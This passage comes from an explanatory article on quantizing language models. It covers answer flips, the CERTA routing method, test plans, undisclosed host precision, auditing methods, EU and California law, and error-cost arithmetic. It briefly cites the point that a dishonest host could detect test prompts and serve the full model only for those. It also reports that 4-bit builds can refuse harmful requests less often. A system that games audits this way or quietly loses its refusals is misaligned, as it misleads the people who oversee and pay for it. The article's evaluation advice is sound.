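The 4-bit builds changed 3.5 to 5.8% of the answers, well above the 0.92% from the largest other source. The 8-bit builds were closer to the noise. Q8_0 changed 21 of Clef-flash's answers, while merely restarting the NVFP4 build changed 20. Within llama.cpp, though, restarts changed nothing, so the Q8_0 changes there do come from quantization. (Zero changes in 2,400 still allow a rate of up to 0.15%.)

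A difference like the one in the kernel row can easily go unnoticed, because the version of Transformers used in the test selected the routine based on which other packages were installed and didn't report which one it used.

Measuring the noise takes more than one restart. When Blagojevich and Sunderland started Clef's NVFP4 build a third time, it differed from the second run on 4 answers and from the first on 22. Clef-flash's FP8 build differed from the 16-bit model on 51 answers when the 16-bit model ran in vLLM, but on only 47 when it ran in Transformers, because some of the changes from quantization and software canceled out. This is another reason to distrust comparisons across software, such as Kadadekar's.

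A build can pass a strict accuracy test and still change many answers. In a larger test of 31,275 questions, Clef's Q4_K_M build was 0.02 percentage points less accurate than the original (95% interval −0.20 to +0.16), so it would pass even if the allowed loss were only half a point. But it changed 1,000 answers, of which 436 went from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right, and 134 from one wrong answer to another. Where individual decisions matter, the deployer also needs to limit the share of answers that go from right to wrong.

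A loss can also be statistically significant but well within the margin. Clef's NVFP4 build lost 0.65 points, with an interval from −0.87 to −0.42, against a margin of 2 points.

The noise may be larger in other setups, since the study covers only one device and two related models that pick a single option instead of writing long answers. Blagojevich and Sunderland cite work by Pape, Evertz and Schönherr in which changing the engine alone moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points.

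### Letting the quantized model answer only the clear cases

A deployer can use a quantized build for some requests and the original model for the rest. In *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?*, Lazem and Teahan (2026) let a quantized model answer when its decision margin is wide and pass the other cases to the 16-bit original. The decision margin is the gap between the scores the model gives to its two possible answers, and is unrelated to the non-inferiority margin.

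They tested 11 models with 7 to 72 billion weights. Each model had to accept or reject information that another model had extracted from published, anonymized patient reports, such as the name of a disease. There were 2,500 decisions, half for setting the thresholds and half for testing them, with no patient in both halves. The method, called CERTA, works as follows:

1. Run the quantized model and the original on the first half of the cases, and record each decision margin and whether the two models disagree.
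2. For each of 50 possible thresholds, count the disagreements among cases with a margin at least that wide, and compute an upper confidence limit for the disagreement rate.
3. Choose the lowest threshold whose limit is within the target, for example 5%. If there is none, send every case to the original.
4. In use, let the quantized model answer if its margin reaches the threshold, and otherwise ask the original.

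CERTA sets separate thresholds for "accept" and "reject". With a single threshold, the overall disagreement rate could stay within 5% while the rate for the rarer answer was much higher. For OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model, 17.4% of the quantized model's rejections differed from the original model's answers.

The formal guarantee is that, with 90% confidence, the original model would disagree with at most 5% of the "accept" answers the quantized model gives and at most 5% of the "reject" answers. This requires future cases to come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, with one decision per independent patient. The candidate thresholds must also come from different data than the confidence limits. The guarantee limits the rate of disagreement across many cases. It doesn't ensure that the two models agree on any single patient or that the original is right.

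Rare answers need many calibration cases for the same reason that rare harms need many prompts. The confidence limit also has to allow for the 50 thresholds and two types of answer, so even a type with no disagreements needs about 135 cases to meet a 5% target. The quantized OpenBioLLM-70B had only 91 rejections, so CERTA sent all of them to the original model.

With a 5% target and NF4, the 4-bit format in the bitsandbytes library, the models passed on between 1.1% of cases (Qwen2.5-72B) and 20.2% (MMed-Llama-3-8B). These figures come from a version that uses the same data for the thresholds and the limits, so the formal guarantee doesn't apply to them. For the version with the guarantee, Lazem and Teahan's results imply a range of roughly 2 to 31%. At a stricter target of 1%, even Qwen2.5-72B passed on 45.6% of cases in the version without the guarantee.

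The quantized Qwen2.5-72B used 43.0 GB of memory at its peak, compared with 146.3 GB for the original, but the original must stay available for the cases passed on to it. The method therefore saves the most memory where many sites can share one copy of the original. It also suits decisions with a few fixed answers better than open-ended chat, where no single score gap describes a whole reply.

### A test plan

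The following plan compares one quantized build with its original.

1. **Set the criteria before seeing results.** Write down the prompts, the scoring rules and a margin for each measure, including ordinary tasks, refusals of harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones. Patodiya set the margin for code models only afterwards. Add an absolute limit for the most serious failures.

2. **Test the exact file that users will get.** Use the same type of chip and the same KV cache precision as in service. A reassuring label is no substitute. In Lazem and Teahan's tests, the 8-bit format in bitsandbytes made two 70-billion-weight models produce degenerate output.

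3. **Change only the weights.** Run the original in the same engine, with the same prompts, chat template, sampling settings and token limit, and record which kernels ran. Score both models' answers with the same rules too. In one of Singh's tests, a different rule for extracting the final answer raised a model's GSM8K score from 23.2% to 56.6% without changing a word of its output.

4. **Run a pilot to estimate the flip rate.** Twelve flips in 200 items suggest a rate of 6%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 10%. At 10%, a 2-point margin needs about 1,550 items instead of 928, so it is safer to plan for the higher figure.

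5. **Run the quality and safety tests side by side.** Neither a good quality score nor Kadadekar's refusal-wording screen can replace the safety tests. Include the languages that users write in.

6. **Measure the noise.** Restart the quantized build at least twice and repeat part of the test each time. If the service uses a temperature above zero, collect several replies to each prompt from both models. Ten replies to each of 100 prompts don't count as 1,000 items, because replies to the same prompt tend to be alike.

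7. **Read the flips.** A test with 1,000 items and a 6% flip rate produces only 60, few enough for a person to check. This can reveal mistakes by the judge, or losses concentrated in one subject or language.

8. **Approve the build only if it passes every measure.** An inconclusive result calls for more items. With four independent measures at 80% power each, a build as good as the original would pass all four only 41% of the time. Raising the power of each to 95% brings this to 81%, and takes about 1,620 items per measure at a 6% flip rate and a 2-point margin.

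9. **Confirm the choice on new items.** If the deployer tried several builds and picked the one with the best scores, part of its lead is probably luck. Repeat the test whenever the file, engine or type of chip changes.

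## Who sets the precision and who is told

The test plan above assumes that the deployer knows which build is running and notices when it changes. A deployer who downloads the model file can do both, but one who pays per token for a hosted model often can't, because the developer, a converter and the hosting company may each have influenced the precision.

### From developer to user

The developer chooses the precision of the released weights and usually publishes it. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss gives the 4-bit format, and NVIDIA's page for Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Thinking describes the model as natively INT4.

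Converters then make smaller builds. Willison noted in August 2025 that most developers leave this work to the community and to hosting companies. Some converters state clearly who is responsible for what. On the card for *Kimi K3 W4AFP8*, its build of a newer Moonshot AI model, VESSL AI credits itself with the quantization and evaluation and Moonshot AI with the underlying model.

Two providers' builds of the same model can differ even before any rounding. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) compared two providers' llama.cpp builds of Llama-3.2-1B on 429 word definitions, and only 63 were identical at 16 bits. Both providers' Q2 builds lost more of the ability to define words than to use them, but the size of the loss differed. A test of one provider's build is therefore only a rough guide to the other's.

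The host can convert the model again, round the KV cache or change the serving software, and the user learns only what the host reports. A popular model may have many hosts. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, counted 29 hosts on one platform in late 2025, 23 of which offered DeepSeek-V3.1.

Many users reach these hosts through a router, a service that passes each request to one of them. OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* documentation explains how to restrict requests to hosts that use particular formats, from 4-bit integers to 32-bit numbers. Without that setting, the router considers hosts at any precision and picks partly at random, so two identical prompts may go to an FP8 build and a 4-bit build. The accepted values for a host's precision include "unknown". *compar:IA* (2026) describes the French government's site for comparing models, whose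 team tries to avoid heavily quantized versions. The paper warns that some hosts may use 8 bits or fewer "without explicit disclosure".

Even an accurate label such as "FP4" omits the conversion method, the average bits per weight and the precision of the KV cache. If a model was released at 4 bits, the label "int4" may simply mean the original model.

### Differences between hosts

The same model can score very differently at different hosts. Citing data from the research organization Epoch AI, the news site The Decoder reports that GLM-4.6 scored about 80% on GPQA Diamond at some hosts and below 40% at others. Ordinary 4-bit rounding lowers scores on such tests by a point or two, so a 40-point gap almost certainly has another cause. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* identifies bugs and instability at hosts as the biggest source of evaluation errors, especially for new models.

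OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is a useful check because every host starts from the same 4-bit file. Early scores still varied between hosts. According to Durner, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis found that the model scored 6.3 points lower on GPQA Diamond on Amazon's Bedrock than at the best host, and about 10 points lower on AIME 2025. Clark (2025) writes in *Provider Variance* that hosts differed significantly six days after release, but that most had similar scores by the following month. Clark, who works at OpenRouter, attributes the convergence to hosts improving their serving software.

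Tool calls, in which a model writes a structured request for another program to run, are especially easy to break. The model has to receive its instructions in the right chat template, and a parser has to extract the request from its reply. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces problems with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 partly to outdated templates. Oliva (2026), in *Auto Exacto*, reports that OpenRouter has seen no measurable effect of quantization alone on tool calls, and that the parser is usually at fault.

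OpenRouter has checked billions of tool calls, so it is in a good position to know, but Oliva gives no figures for this claim. The supporting evidence is that hosts with very different precisions had nearly the same median scores on GPQA Diamond. That test is small, and the checks on live tool calls cover format, which a model can get right while choosing the wrong action.

Moonshot AI built its own test after users complained about hosts. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to a host and compares its tool calls with those from the official service. One measure is whether each call has a valid format. The other, trigger similarity, is

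2 × requests where both call a tool ÷ (official calls + host's calls)

and Moonshot AI expects at least 73%. In a test of Kimi K2 Thinking on November 15, 2025, the official service made 1,958 tool calls and the host Fireworks made 1,703, all in a valid format. Fireworks thus called tools 13% less often, a difference that a format check alone would miss. Its similarity could still be as high as 93% (2 × 1,703 ÷ 3,661).

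The 73% threshold is loose. If both services made 1,958 calls, the host would pass even if about 530 of its calls came on requests where the official service made none. Some slack is necessary because the test uses a temperature of 1, so even an unchanged service varies between runs. The test can therefore detect a broken host but probably not a good 8-bit build.

Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, released with Kimi K2.6, describes a broader set of six checks. The first covers sampling settings, because Moonshot AI had traced a significant share of the strange scores to errors in them. Another uses AIME problems, whose long answers can reveal damage that short tests miss, whether from quantization or a faulty KV cache.

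Some evidence does point to quantization. In *Quantized endpoints charge less per token but more per answer*, the newsletter writer collectgarbage compared GLM 5.2 on its developer's FP8 service with FP4 conversions at two other hosts. The FP4 versions used 6% more tokens per problem and sometimes ran on until they hit the token limit. In one case, an FP4 version cost 40% more per answer at the same list price. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which its developer trained for 4-bit weights, performed much more consistently at some of the same hosts. That makes faulty hosting a less likely explanation for the GLM results, though a comparison of two models can't rule it out.

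*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) reports a larger effect. Among 19 services offering gpt-oss-120b, those labeled FP8 or "Turbo" scored 5.5 points lower on MATH-500 and 9 points lower on AIME 2025 than those labeled BF16. But the model has no 16-bit original, and FP8 can represent nearly all of its MXFP4 values exactly, so converting the weights to FP8 should do almost no harm. If the gap is real, rounded activations or other settings are more likely causes. The paper also gives the largest AIME gap as 12.5 points in one place and 9.5 in another.

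In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) began scoring hosts against its own installation of the official weights. A host that matches the installation scores 100%. The installation is a better reference than another host's service, but a low score still doesn't show why a host differs.

### What an outsider can detect

Users of closed models can't check the model they are served against published weights, so they rely on what the developer tells them. In September 2025, after three faults had degraded its Claude models, Anthropic wrote that it never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The statement doesn't include the precision at which Anthropic normally runs its models.

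*Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) found that models can't recognize their own quantization, so asking a model whether it has been quantized doesn't help. The researchers also looked for traces of quantization in answers to 3,000 questions from a 16-bit model and its 8-bit and 4-bit GPTQ builds. A classifier that used the original model's internal activations correctly identified 47.6% of the 4-bit answers, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three versions.

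Some services also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the model's next-token probabilities, which contain far more information than the text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 services from 10 providers every hour for over four months and recorded the log-probabilities for the first token of each reply. They compared each token's average log-probability over 24 queries with its average over the next 24, then averaged the absolute differences across tokens. They flagged a change if this average difference exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its usual level for that service.

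This produced 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models and none in OpenAI's 19 services. When Chauvin and colleagues asked about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply.

The method can't identify what changed, and its field threshold of 1.0 is probably too high to detect most quantization. For small changes, KL divergence is about half the variance of the shift in log-probabilities. The llama.cpp project measured divergences for Llama 3 8B of 0.0014 at Q8_0 and 0.0313 at Q4_K_M, which correspond to typical shifts of about 0.05 and 0.25. Unlikely tokens can shift more, but the threshold would probably miss a switch from 16 to 8 bits and might miss one to 4 bits. If a service already used 8 bits when monitoring began, the method would show no change.

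In controlled tests the method was far more sensitive, detecting changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. Those tests covered fine-tuning, pruning and random noise, but not quantization. Access also limits the method, since only 23% of the services that responded through OpenRouter returned log-probabilities.

With an open model, an auditor can run the official weights and compare their output with a host's. *DiFR* (2025) scored about 500,000 tokens from each of several hosts of Llama 3.1 8B by how far they diverged from its own BF16 copy. A low score is good evidence that the host runs what it advertises, but a high one could come from heavy quantization or just a different chat template. Methods that identify which model family wrote a text are of little use here. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) cites earlier work in which they failed to detect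 quantized substitutes. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that a dishonest host could also recognize test prompts and send only those to the full model.

### Does a safety test cover the quantized build?

Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, argues that developers evaluate models at full precision and then let compressed builds inherit the results. In Ferrara's view, an evaluation is valid only for the exact build tested. The article makes three requests:

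- Retest quantized builds for bias in open-ended answers.
- Record the precision and configuration of the build that was tested.
- Include long, open-ended answers in more than one language in any test used for certification.

The request to record the precision is the easiest to defend, because recording it takes almost no effort and would let a deployer check whether published safety results cover the build in use. The precision would naturally go in a system card (the developer's report on its safety tests) or a model card.

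The case for retesting bias is weaker than the article suggests. Ferrara concedes that any increase in bias with compression depends on the judge, but still concludes that a model can reach users "measurably more biased". The *QuantiBias* study has no 16-bit baseline to support that conclusion, and the article repeats the study's mistaken claim about precision labels. The request for more languages has better support because Al Hakim and colleagues measured safety losses in Korean and Arabic.

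### What the law requires after a change

Ferrara names the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 as laws that rely on model evaluations. Neither has a rule specifically for quantization, and quantizing a model would rarely be enough to trigger a new duty under either.

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, later work by a model's original provider counts as part of the same model, so a provider that quantizes its own model doesn't create a new one. It must still keep its documentation, including evaluation results, up to date.

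A company that modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change is large. As a rough test, the Commission counts a change as large if it used more than a third of the computing that trained the original. The GPTQ conversion of OPT-175B took 4.2 hours on one A100, or at most 4.7 × 10¹⁸ operations. The Commission's rough minimum for a general-purpose model is 10²³ training operations, and a third of that is about 7,000 times what the conversion used. Post-training quantization therefore falls far below the threshold, however much it changes the model's behavior.

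A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", however much computation the modification takes. A modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. Quantization could qualify if, for example, it made a hiring system less accurate than the rules allow. A provider that assessed the quantized build from the start would avoid the second assessment.

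SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must also explain how they decide whether a modification is substantial, so the law leaves that judgment largely to them. A host that only quantizes someone else's model probably has none of these duties.

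Ferrara is therefore right that there is a gap, but it is widest for converters and hosts, because they make many of the builds people use while the duties to evaluate general-purpose models fall mainly on the original developers.

### The case against retesting every build

A full retest takes time and money. Moonshot AI's checks take about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, or 240 GPU-hours. At $3 per GPU-hour, that is about $720 for one build of one very large model, and the checks don't include refusal or bias tests. Smaller models cost less to test, but an uploader such as bartowski, with 27 builds of a single model, would have to run the checks 27 times.

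Many of those tests would also show no measurable change. Kadvani and colleagues found that many published accuracy differences between quantized mid-size models and their originals are smaller than the benchmarks' sampling noise. Refusal rates at 8 bits have also mostly stayed close to those of the original models.

It would also be hard to require a retest for 8-bit rounding but not for other routine changes. In Blagojevich and Sunderland's tests, quantizing to Q8_0 changed only slightly more answers than restarting a 4-bit build did. None of the model cards they reviewed compared the effect of quantization with that of a restart or a different kernel.

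These objections are much weaker at 4 bits and below, where rounding changed several times as many answers and some builds in other studies refused less often. A sensible rule could require developers, converters and hosts to disclose the precision of every build. It could require a full safety retest only when a short comparison shows more changed answers than restarts and software changes cause. It would also need a separate check of refusals, because ordinary questions don't test them.

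## Choosing a level for a given use

A deployer who can test a build still has to decide how much added error to accept for the saving. Some errors lead to expenses the deployer can estimate, such as extra support calls. Others, such as giving someone usable instructions for a weapon, need a fixed limit, however large the saving.

### The steps

1. List the builds that fit the hardware with the context the use needs, including the KV cache for every user.
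2. Write down the errors and harms that matter for this use.
3. Set a limit for each one before testing.
4. Test the listed builds against the original.
5. Discard any build that exceeds a limit, or whose results are too uncertain to rule that out.
6. Choose the cheapest of the rest, counting the cost of its added errors.
7. Keep the previous build and its settings, so that the service can switch back quickly.

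The checks that take the least effort should come first. Singh and colleagues recommend calculating memory before running anything, then measuring accuracy, and timing only the remaining candidates on the real hardware. In their illustration, the memory and accuracy checks eliminate 35 of 50 candidates. In a worked example with image-recognition models on a small NVIDIA computer, five of eleven configurations fall below the 73% accuracy minimum, including all three versions of the fastest model. The procedure has no safety limits, but refusal tests can be run alongside the accuracy test because both need only the model's replies.

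Testing more builds makes it more likely that one passes by chance. If five builds all lie exactly at the limit and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one passes 23% of the time. Cutting each build's chance to 1% brings the total back to about 5%. At a 6% flip rate and a 2-point margin, this stricter test needs about 1,500 items instead of 928. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (2026) formalizes the same idea by deriving upper limits on added loss that account for the choice among candidates, so a deployer can take the smallest build under the limit without further correction.

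### Pricing the errors

For the builds that pass every limit, the quantity to minimize is

monthly cost = running cost + requests × (*r*₁ × *c*₁ + *r*₂ × *c*₂ + …)

where each *r* is the added rate of one kind of error compared with the original, as a share of all requests, and each *c* is the average cost of one such error.

Suppose a service receives a million requests a month, of which 1,000 are harmful. The 8-bit build saves $4,000 a month with no measured loss. The 4.5-bit build saves $9,000, but it makes 2,000 more ordinary errors that cost $1 each and answers 30 more harmful requests.

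| | 16-bit original | 8-bit | 4.5-bit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Running cost | $20,000 | $16,000 | $11,000 |
| Added ordinary errors | – | $0 | $2,000 |
| Added answers to harmful requests | – | 0 | 30 |
| Total, at $100 per harmful answer | $20,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Total, at $500 per harmful answer | $20,000 | $16,000 | $28,000 |

The two quantized builds cost the same when each harmful answer costs $100. At $500, the 4.5-bit build costs $8,000 more than not quantizing.

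The 30 extra answers are 3% of the harmful requests but 0.003% of all requests. A test on 1,000 randomly chosen requests would contain about one harmful request, so it would almost certainly miss the change. The deployer has to test harmful requests separately and scale the result to their share of the traffic.

The figure of 30 is also uncertain. Suppose it comes from a test with 1,000 harmful prompts, in which 45 replies changed from refusal to compliance and 15 changed the other way. The 95% confidence interval is then about 15 to 45 extra answers a month:

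| Added harmful answers | Cost per answer at which the 8-bit and 4.5-bit builds are equal | 4.5-bit total at $100 | 4.5-bit total at $500 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 15 | $200 | $14,500 | $20,500 |
| 30 | $100 | $16,000 | $28,000 |
| 45 | $67 | $17,500 | $35,500 |

At $500 per harmful answer, the 8-bit build is cheaper across the whole interval, so more testing wouldn't change the choice. At $100, either build could be cheaper. With only 220 prompts and the same rates, the interval would run from 2 fewer harmful answers to 62 more, and either build could be cheaper even at $500.

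The 8-bit build's "no measured loss" also has a margin of error. If five replies changed in each direction, the build could still be answering about 6 more harmful requests a month. At $500 each, those would cancel about $3,000 of its $4,000 saving.

### Why severe harms get a fixed limit

In the formula, a large enough saving can justify any harm. At $500 per harmful answer, the 4.5-bit build would become the cheapest choice if it saved more than $21,000 a month instead of $9,000. That trade is reasonable if the harm is a complaint the company has to handle, but not if it is an injury to someone who gets no share of the saving.

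The formula is also unreliable for rare harms. Suppose ten of the monthly requests ask for help with a weapon, and the deployer puts the cost of one usable answer at $10 million. If a build gives no usable answers to 1,000 test prompts, its measured rate is zero, so the formula adds no cost for this harm. But the true rate could be as high as 0.3%, which would add $300,000 a month, far more than the service costs to run. The result depends almost entirely on the true rate and the cost assigned to a usable answer, and nobody knows either number.

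A fixed limit avoids this by requiring evidence that the rate is low enough, whatever the saving. The limit should also apply to the 16-bit original. If the original exceeds it, changing the precision is unlikely to help, and the service needs a different model or another safeguard.

### Five uses

The levels below are starting points for testing, and a different model or method could change any of them.

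| Use | Start with | Decisive test | What would change the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private drafting on a laptop | Q4_K_M | The user's own documents | Too little memory, or work that depends on recalled facts |
| Public chatbot | 8-bit weights and activations | Refusal of harmful and harmless requests | Light traffic, which favors 4-bit weights |
| Coding agent | 4-bit weights | Complete tasks in a copy of a real project | Access to systems where a wrong command does lasting damage |
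| Clinical triage | 16-bit original | Missed urgent cases | An 8-bit build that passes with a separate limit for each urgency level |
| Service in several languages | 8-bit weights | Refusals and task quality in each language | A 4-bit build that passes in the weakest language |

In private drafting, the user reads every reply and can fix most errors in a few seconds. Kurt suggests Q4_K_S, which is slightly smaller than Q4_K_M, as the default for chat on an ordinary processor. In Kurt's tests of Llama-3.1-8B, Q4_K_S averaged 69.2 on five benchmarks, against 69.5 for the 16-bit original. The smallest 3-bit build, Q3_K_S, averaged 65.5, and its score on grade-school math fell from 77.6 to 68.3. Trying the model on a few documents is enough to reveal a broken file, such as the 3-bit build in Patodiya's tests that solved almost nothing. If Q4_K_M doesn't fit, a smaller model at that level is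 usually better than the larger one below about 3.5 bits.

A public chatbot receives requests from people who want to misuse it, so refusals matter more. For such a chatbot, 8 bits is often also the cheapest level. Kurtić and colleagues timed a chat task with Llama 3.1 70B. On a busy server with four H100s, a dollar paid for about 2,900 queries at 16 bits, 5,400 at 8 bits and 4,700 with 4-bit weights. With one request at a time, it paid for 71, 132 and 153 queries, respectively. So 4 bits makes the most financial sense for a chatbot with little traffic, where the total saving is small. The refusal test should include conversations with several turns, because people can work toward a harmful request gradually. Kadadekar's tests used only single messages.

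Coding agents write long outputs, which favors 4-bit weights when one person uses the model. On a single A6000, Llama 3.1 8B completed 183 code-completion queries per dollar at 16 bits, 284 at 8 bits and 462 with 4-bit weights. When a team shared the card, both quantized builds completed about 9,800 queries per dollar, so the 4-bit build no longer had an advantage over the 8-bit one.

*Quantize with Confidence?* (Afrin, Haque and Mastropaolo, 2026) compares 4-bit methods on two families of code models. Quantization reduced Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's memory use from 14.2 GB to about 5 GB. Most methods preserved the share of correct programs, and the security of the generated code stayed stable. These tests cover the code a model writes, but an agent also runs commands, so the test that decides the level for an agent has to count accidents such as deleted files and leaked passwords as well as finished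 tasks. If the agent can reach systems with no backup, restricting its permissions is more useful than using a higher-precision model.

In clinical triage, a missed emergency can be fatal, so the original model should stay in use until a quantized build has passed a test on real cases. Lazem and Teahan found that with simple 8-bit rounding, all eleven models could answer at least 99.8% of cases within a 5% limit on disagreement with the original. But they tested whether a model could check extracted facts, and they explicitly exclude triage from their claims. They also kept the rounded numbers in a 16-bit format, so the rounding saved no memory.

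Agreement with the original model doesn't measure accuracy. On a human-labeled set of disease names, the 4-bit version of OpenBioLLM-70B scored 0.13 lower than its original on a scale from 0 to 1, while the 4-bit version of MMed-Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.08 higher than its original. Lazem and Teahan think the most valuable next step is a study in which clinicians grade the cases where a quantized model and its original disagree.

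The mix of cases matters too. The test set was half "accept" and half "reject", but a triage service may see few emergencies. When the mix changed, only separate thresholds for the two answers kept disagreement within the limit.

Any threshold for passing a case to a person must be set using the build that will be deployed. *Chinese Decision* (2026) compares three small models with their Q8_0 builds on 307,900 decisions. Accuracy changed by at most 0.018 points, but about 1% of the top answers differed, and some probabilities moved by 0.17 to 0.28. Shifts that large could move a case across the threshold. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) recommends recalibrating at the precision in use. In its tests, 4-bit rounding lowered accuracy by 2.8 to 3.7 points and had a larger effect on how often the models' confidence was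 high enough for them to answer.

For a service in several languages, an average can hide a large loss in one of them. Al Hakim and colleagues measured 4-bit losses of 0.9 points in English and 5.7 in Korean. With those losses, a service with 80% English and 20% Korean requests would lose 1.9 points on average. That is just within a 2-point margin, although the loss in Korean is three times the average. Each language therefore needs its own limit. Losses are much smaller at 8 bits, so that level is a reasonable place to start.

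Sending English requests to a 4-bit build and the rest to an 8-bit one would rarely help on a single machine. The two copies together take about 13 bits per weight, more than the 8-bit build alone.

### Other ways to save

There are ways to fit a model on a given chip besides reducing the precision of its weights. At 8.5 bits per weight, with one user and a full 262,144-token context, Qwen3.8-27B needs 28.7 GB for the weights and 17.2 GB for the 16-bit cache.

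| Change | Memory freed |
|---|---:|
| Weights from 8.5 to 4.5 bits | 13.5 GB |
| Context from 262,144 to 32,768 tokens | 15.0 GB |
| KV cache from 16 to 8 bits | 8.6 GB |
| A 14-billion-weight model at 8.5 bits, weights only | 13.8 GB |

Shortening the context is the least risky change if users don't need the full length. It frees more memory here than moving to 4.5 bits, and it doesn't change the replies to texts that still fit. It won't help much if most requests are already short.

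A quantized cache is most useful with many users or long texts, but it can also reduce refusals, so it needs the same tests as a new build.

A smaller model saves energy as well as memory. Patodiya calculated how much more energy a larger model used for each additional coding task it solved, with every model at Q4_K_M. Moving from 1.5 to 3 billion weights took 259 joules per extra task, and moving from 3 to 7 billion took 1,077. However, the smaller model is usually less capable, and its safety training may differ. The deployer has to evaluate it as a new model, because a low flip rate against the larger one isn't a realistic goal.

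A safety filter is a separate model that checks requests and replies and blocks the harmful ones. In the invented example, a filter that caught 80% of the added harmful answers would leave 6 of the 30. With both builds behind the filter, the 8-bit and 4.5-bit builds would have equal total costs if each harmful answer cost $500, up from $100 without the filter. But a filter that wrongly blocked 0.1% of harmless requests would turn away about 1,000 people a month. An 8-billion-weight filter at 8.5 bits would also use 8.5 GB of memory, nearly two thirds of what the 27-billion-weight model saves by going from 8.5 to 4.5 bits. The deployer should test the filter together with the quantized build, since the filter may miss the same disguised requests that the model now answers.

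The last alternative is to send uncertain cases to the 16-bit original. Lazem and Teahan calculate the average cost in bits as

*k* × *C* + 16 × (1 − *C*)

where *k* is the quantized model's bits and *C* is the share of cases it answers. By this formula, a 4-bit model with the original as backup is cheaper than an 8-bit model alone if it answers more than two thirds of the cases.

That threshold is too low for running costs, because the quantized model has to process every case before the software can select which ones to pass on. The first term should therefore be *k* instead of *k* × *C*, which means the 4-bit model has to answer more than 75% of the cases. The calculation also leaves out the cost of keeping the original available, and the number of bits is only a rough guide to speed. In Lazem and Teahan's tests, the 70-billion-weight models processed about 5.0 prompts per second in the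 4-bit format that saved memory, compared with 8.6 to 9.1 for rounded models stored at 16 bits.

### Published advice

Researchers who recommend a level have usually tested one kind of loss on a few models, which explains much of their disagreement.

| Source | Advice | Tested on | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurtić and colleagues | 4-bit weights for single requests, 8-bit weights and activations for many at once | Llama 3.1, 8 to 405 billion weights | Refusals, quantized caches, multilingual use |
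| Kurt | Q4_K_S or Q5_0 for most uses, Q6_K or Q8_0 to stay close to the original | Llama-3.1-8B | Refusals, other models |
| Patodiya | Q4_K_M from 1.5 billion weights up | Qwen2.5-Coder, up to 7 billion weights | Everything except short Python tasks |
| Afrin and colleagues | A method chosen by the main constraint, such as speed or correctness | Two families of code models | Chat, refusals |
| Kadadekar | Q5_K_M as a cautious lower limit, with direct safety tests for AWQ and GPTQ | Six models, up to 7.6 billion weights | Larger models, long conversations, other languages |

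The main disagreement is whether 4-bit builds are a suitable default. Kurt and Patodiya favor them because ability held up in their tests. Kadadekar tested refusals and advises caution at Q4_K_M and below. But by the judge's count, refusals changed equally little at Q4_K_M and Q5_K_M. The evidence supports testing a Q4_K_M build's refusals directly but doesn't show that Q5_K_M is safe enough to skip the test.

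Kurt prefers Q5_0 to Q6_K and Q8_0 because it is smaller and had a higher average score (69.9, compared with 69.2 and 69.4). Kurt warns that small gains over the original may be noise, and the same warning applies to differences this small between builds. Kurt's speed measurements are hard to apply elsewhere. Q8_0 generated 5.0 tokens per second and Q4_K_S 4.7, even though Q8_0 reads nearly twice as much data for each token, which probably reflects the server and software used.

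Researchers also disagree on the best 4-bit method. Afrin and colleagues recommend AQLM when correctness matters most, because on one Python test it was the only method that significantly improved on the original model. Rounding rarely improves a model, so that gain may well be due to chance. Kurtić and colleagues left AQLM and similar methods out of their comparison because these methods run inefficiently with more than one request at a time. AQLM is therefore a poor choice for a busy service, even if its small advantage in correctness is real.

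The advice on 8 bits is more consistent. *Towards Green AI* (2026) reports that several 8-bit methods mostly stayed within 2.5% of the original model's accuracy, while losses at 4 bits depended heavily on the method and the task. This fits Kurtić and colleagues' results.

More elaborate conversions haven't yet replaced uniform 4-bit conversion for small models. *Selection Policies for Equal-Byte Mixed-Precision Quantization of Small Language Models* (2026) describes a search for the best way to divide bits among layers. The resulting models predicted text slightly better than uniform 4-bit models of the same size but did no better on 400 multiple-choice science questions. The paper still recommends uniform 4-bit conversion for anyone who needs a model immediately.

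Several model developers show which quantization level they prefer mainly through the low-bit files they publish, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, Google with Gemma 4 and NVIDIA with Nemotron 3 Ultra. These releases suggest that the developers consider about 4 to 5 bits per weight good enough for some of their own models, but not that someone else's 4-bit conversion of a different model is good enough.

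### When to reopen the decision

Singh and colleagues recommend a new evaluation whenever the model, hardware, or workload changes. A new workload can change the ranking of builds because waiting times rise steeply as a server approaches full load. In their simple queueing model, a small slowdown per request matters 6.25 times as much at 80% load as at 50%. They also warn against timing a build with one request and then deploying it with 32.

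The number of harmful requests can also grow. If it tripled to 3,000 a month in the invented example, the 4.5-bit build would answer 90 more of them than the original model would. The 4.5-bit build would then cost more than the 8-bit build if each harmful answer cost over $33, compared with a threshold of $100 before the increase. A deployer should therefore track the number of harmful requests, even when the model has not changed.

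Apart from a new file or new serving software, several other changes call for at least a short repeat of the tests:

- The service adds a language or a new group of users.
- The model gains access to tools, so a wrong answer can become a wrong action.
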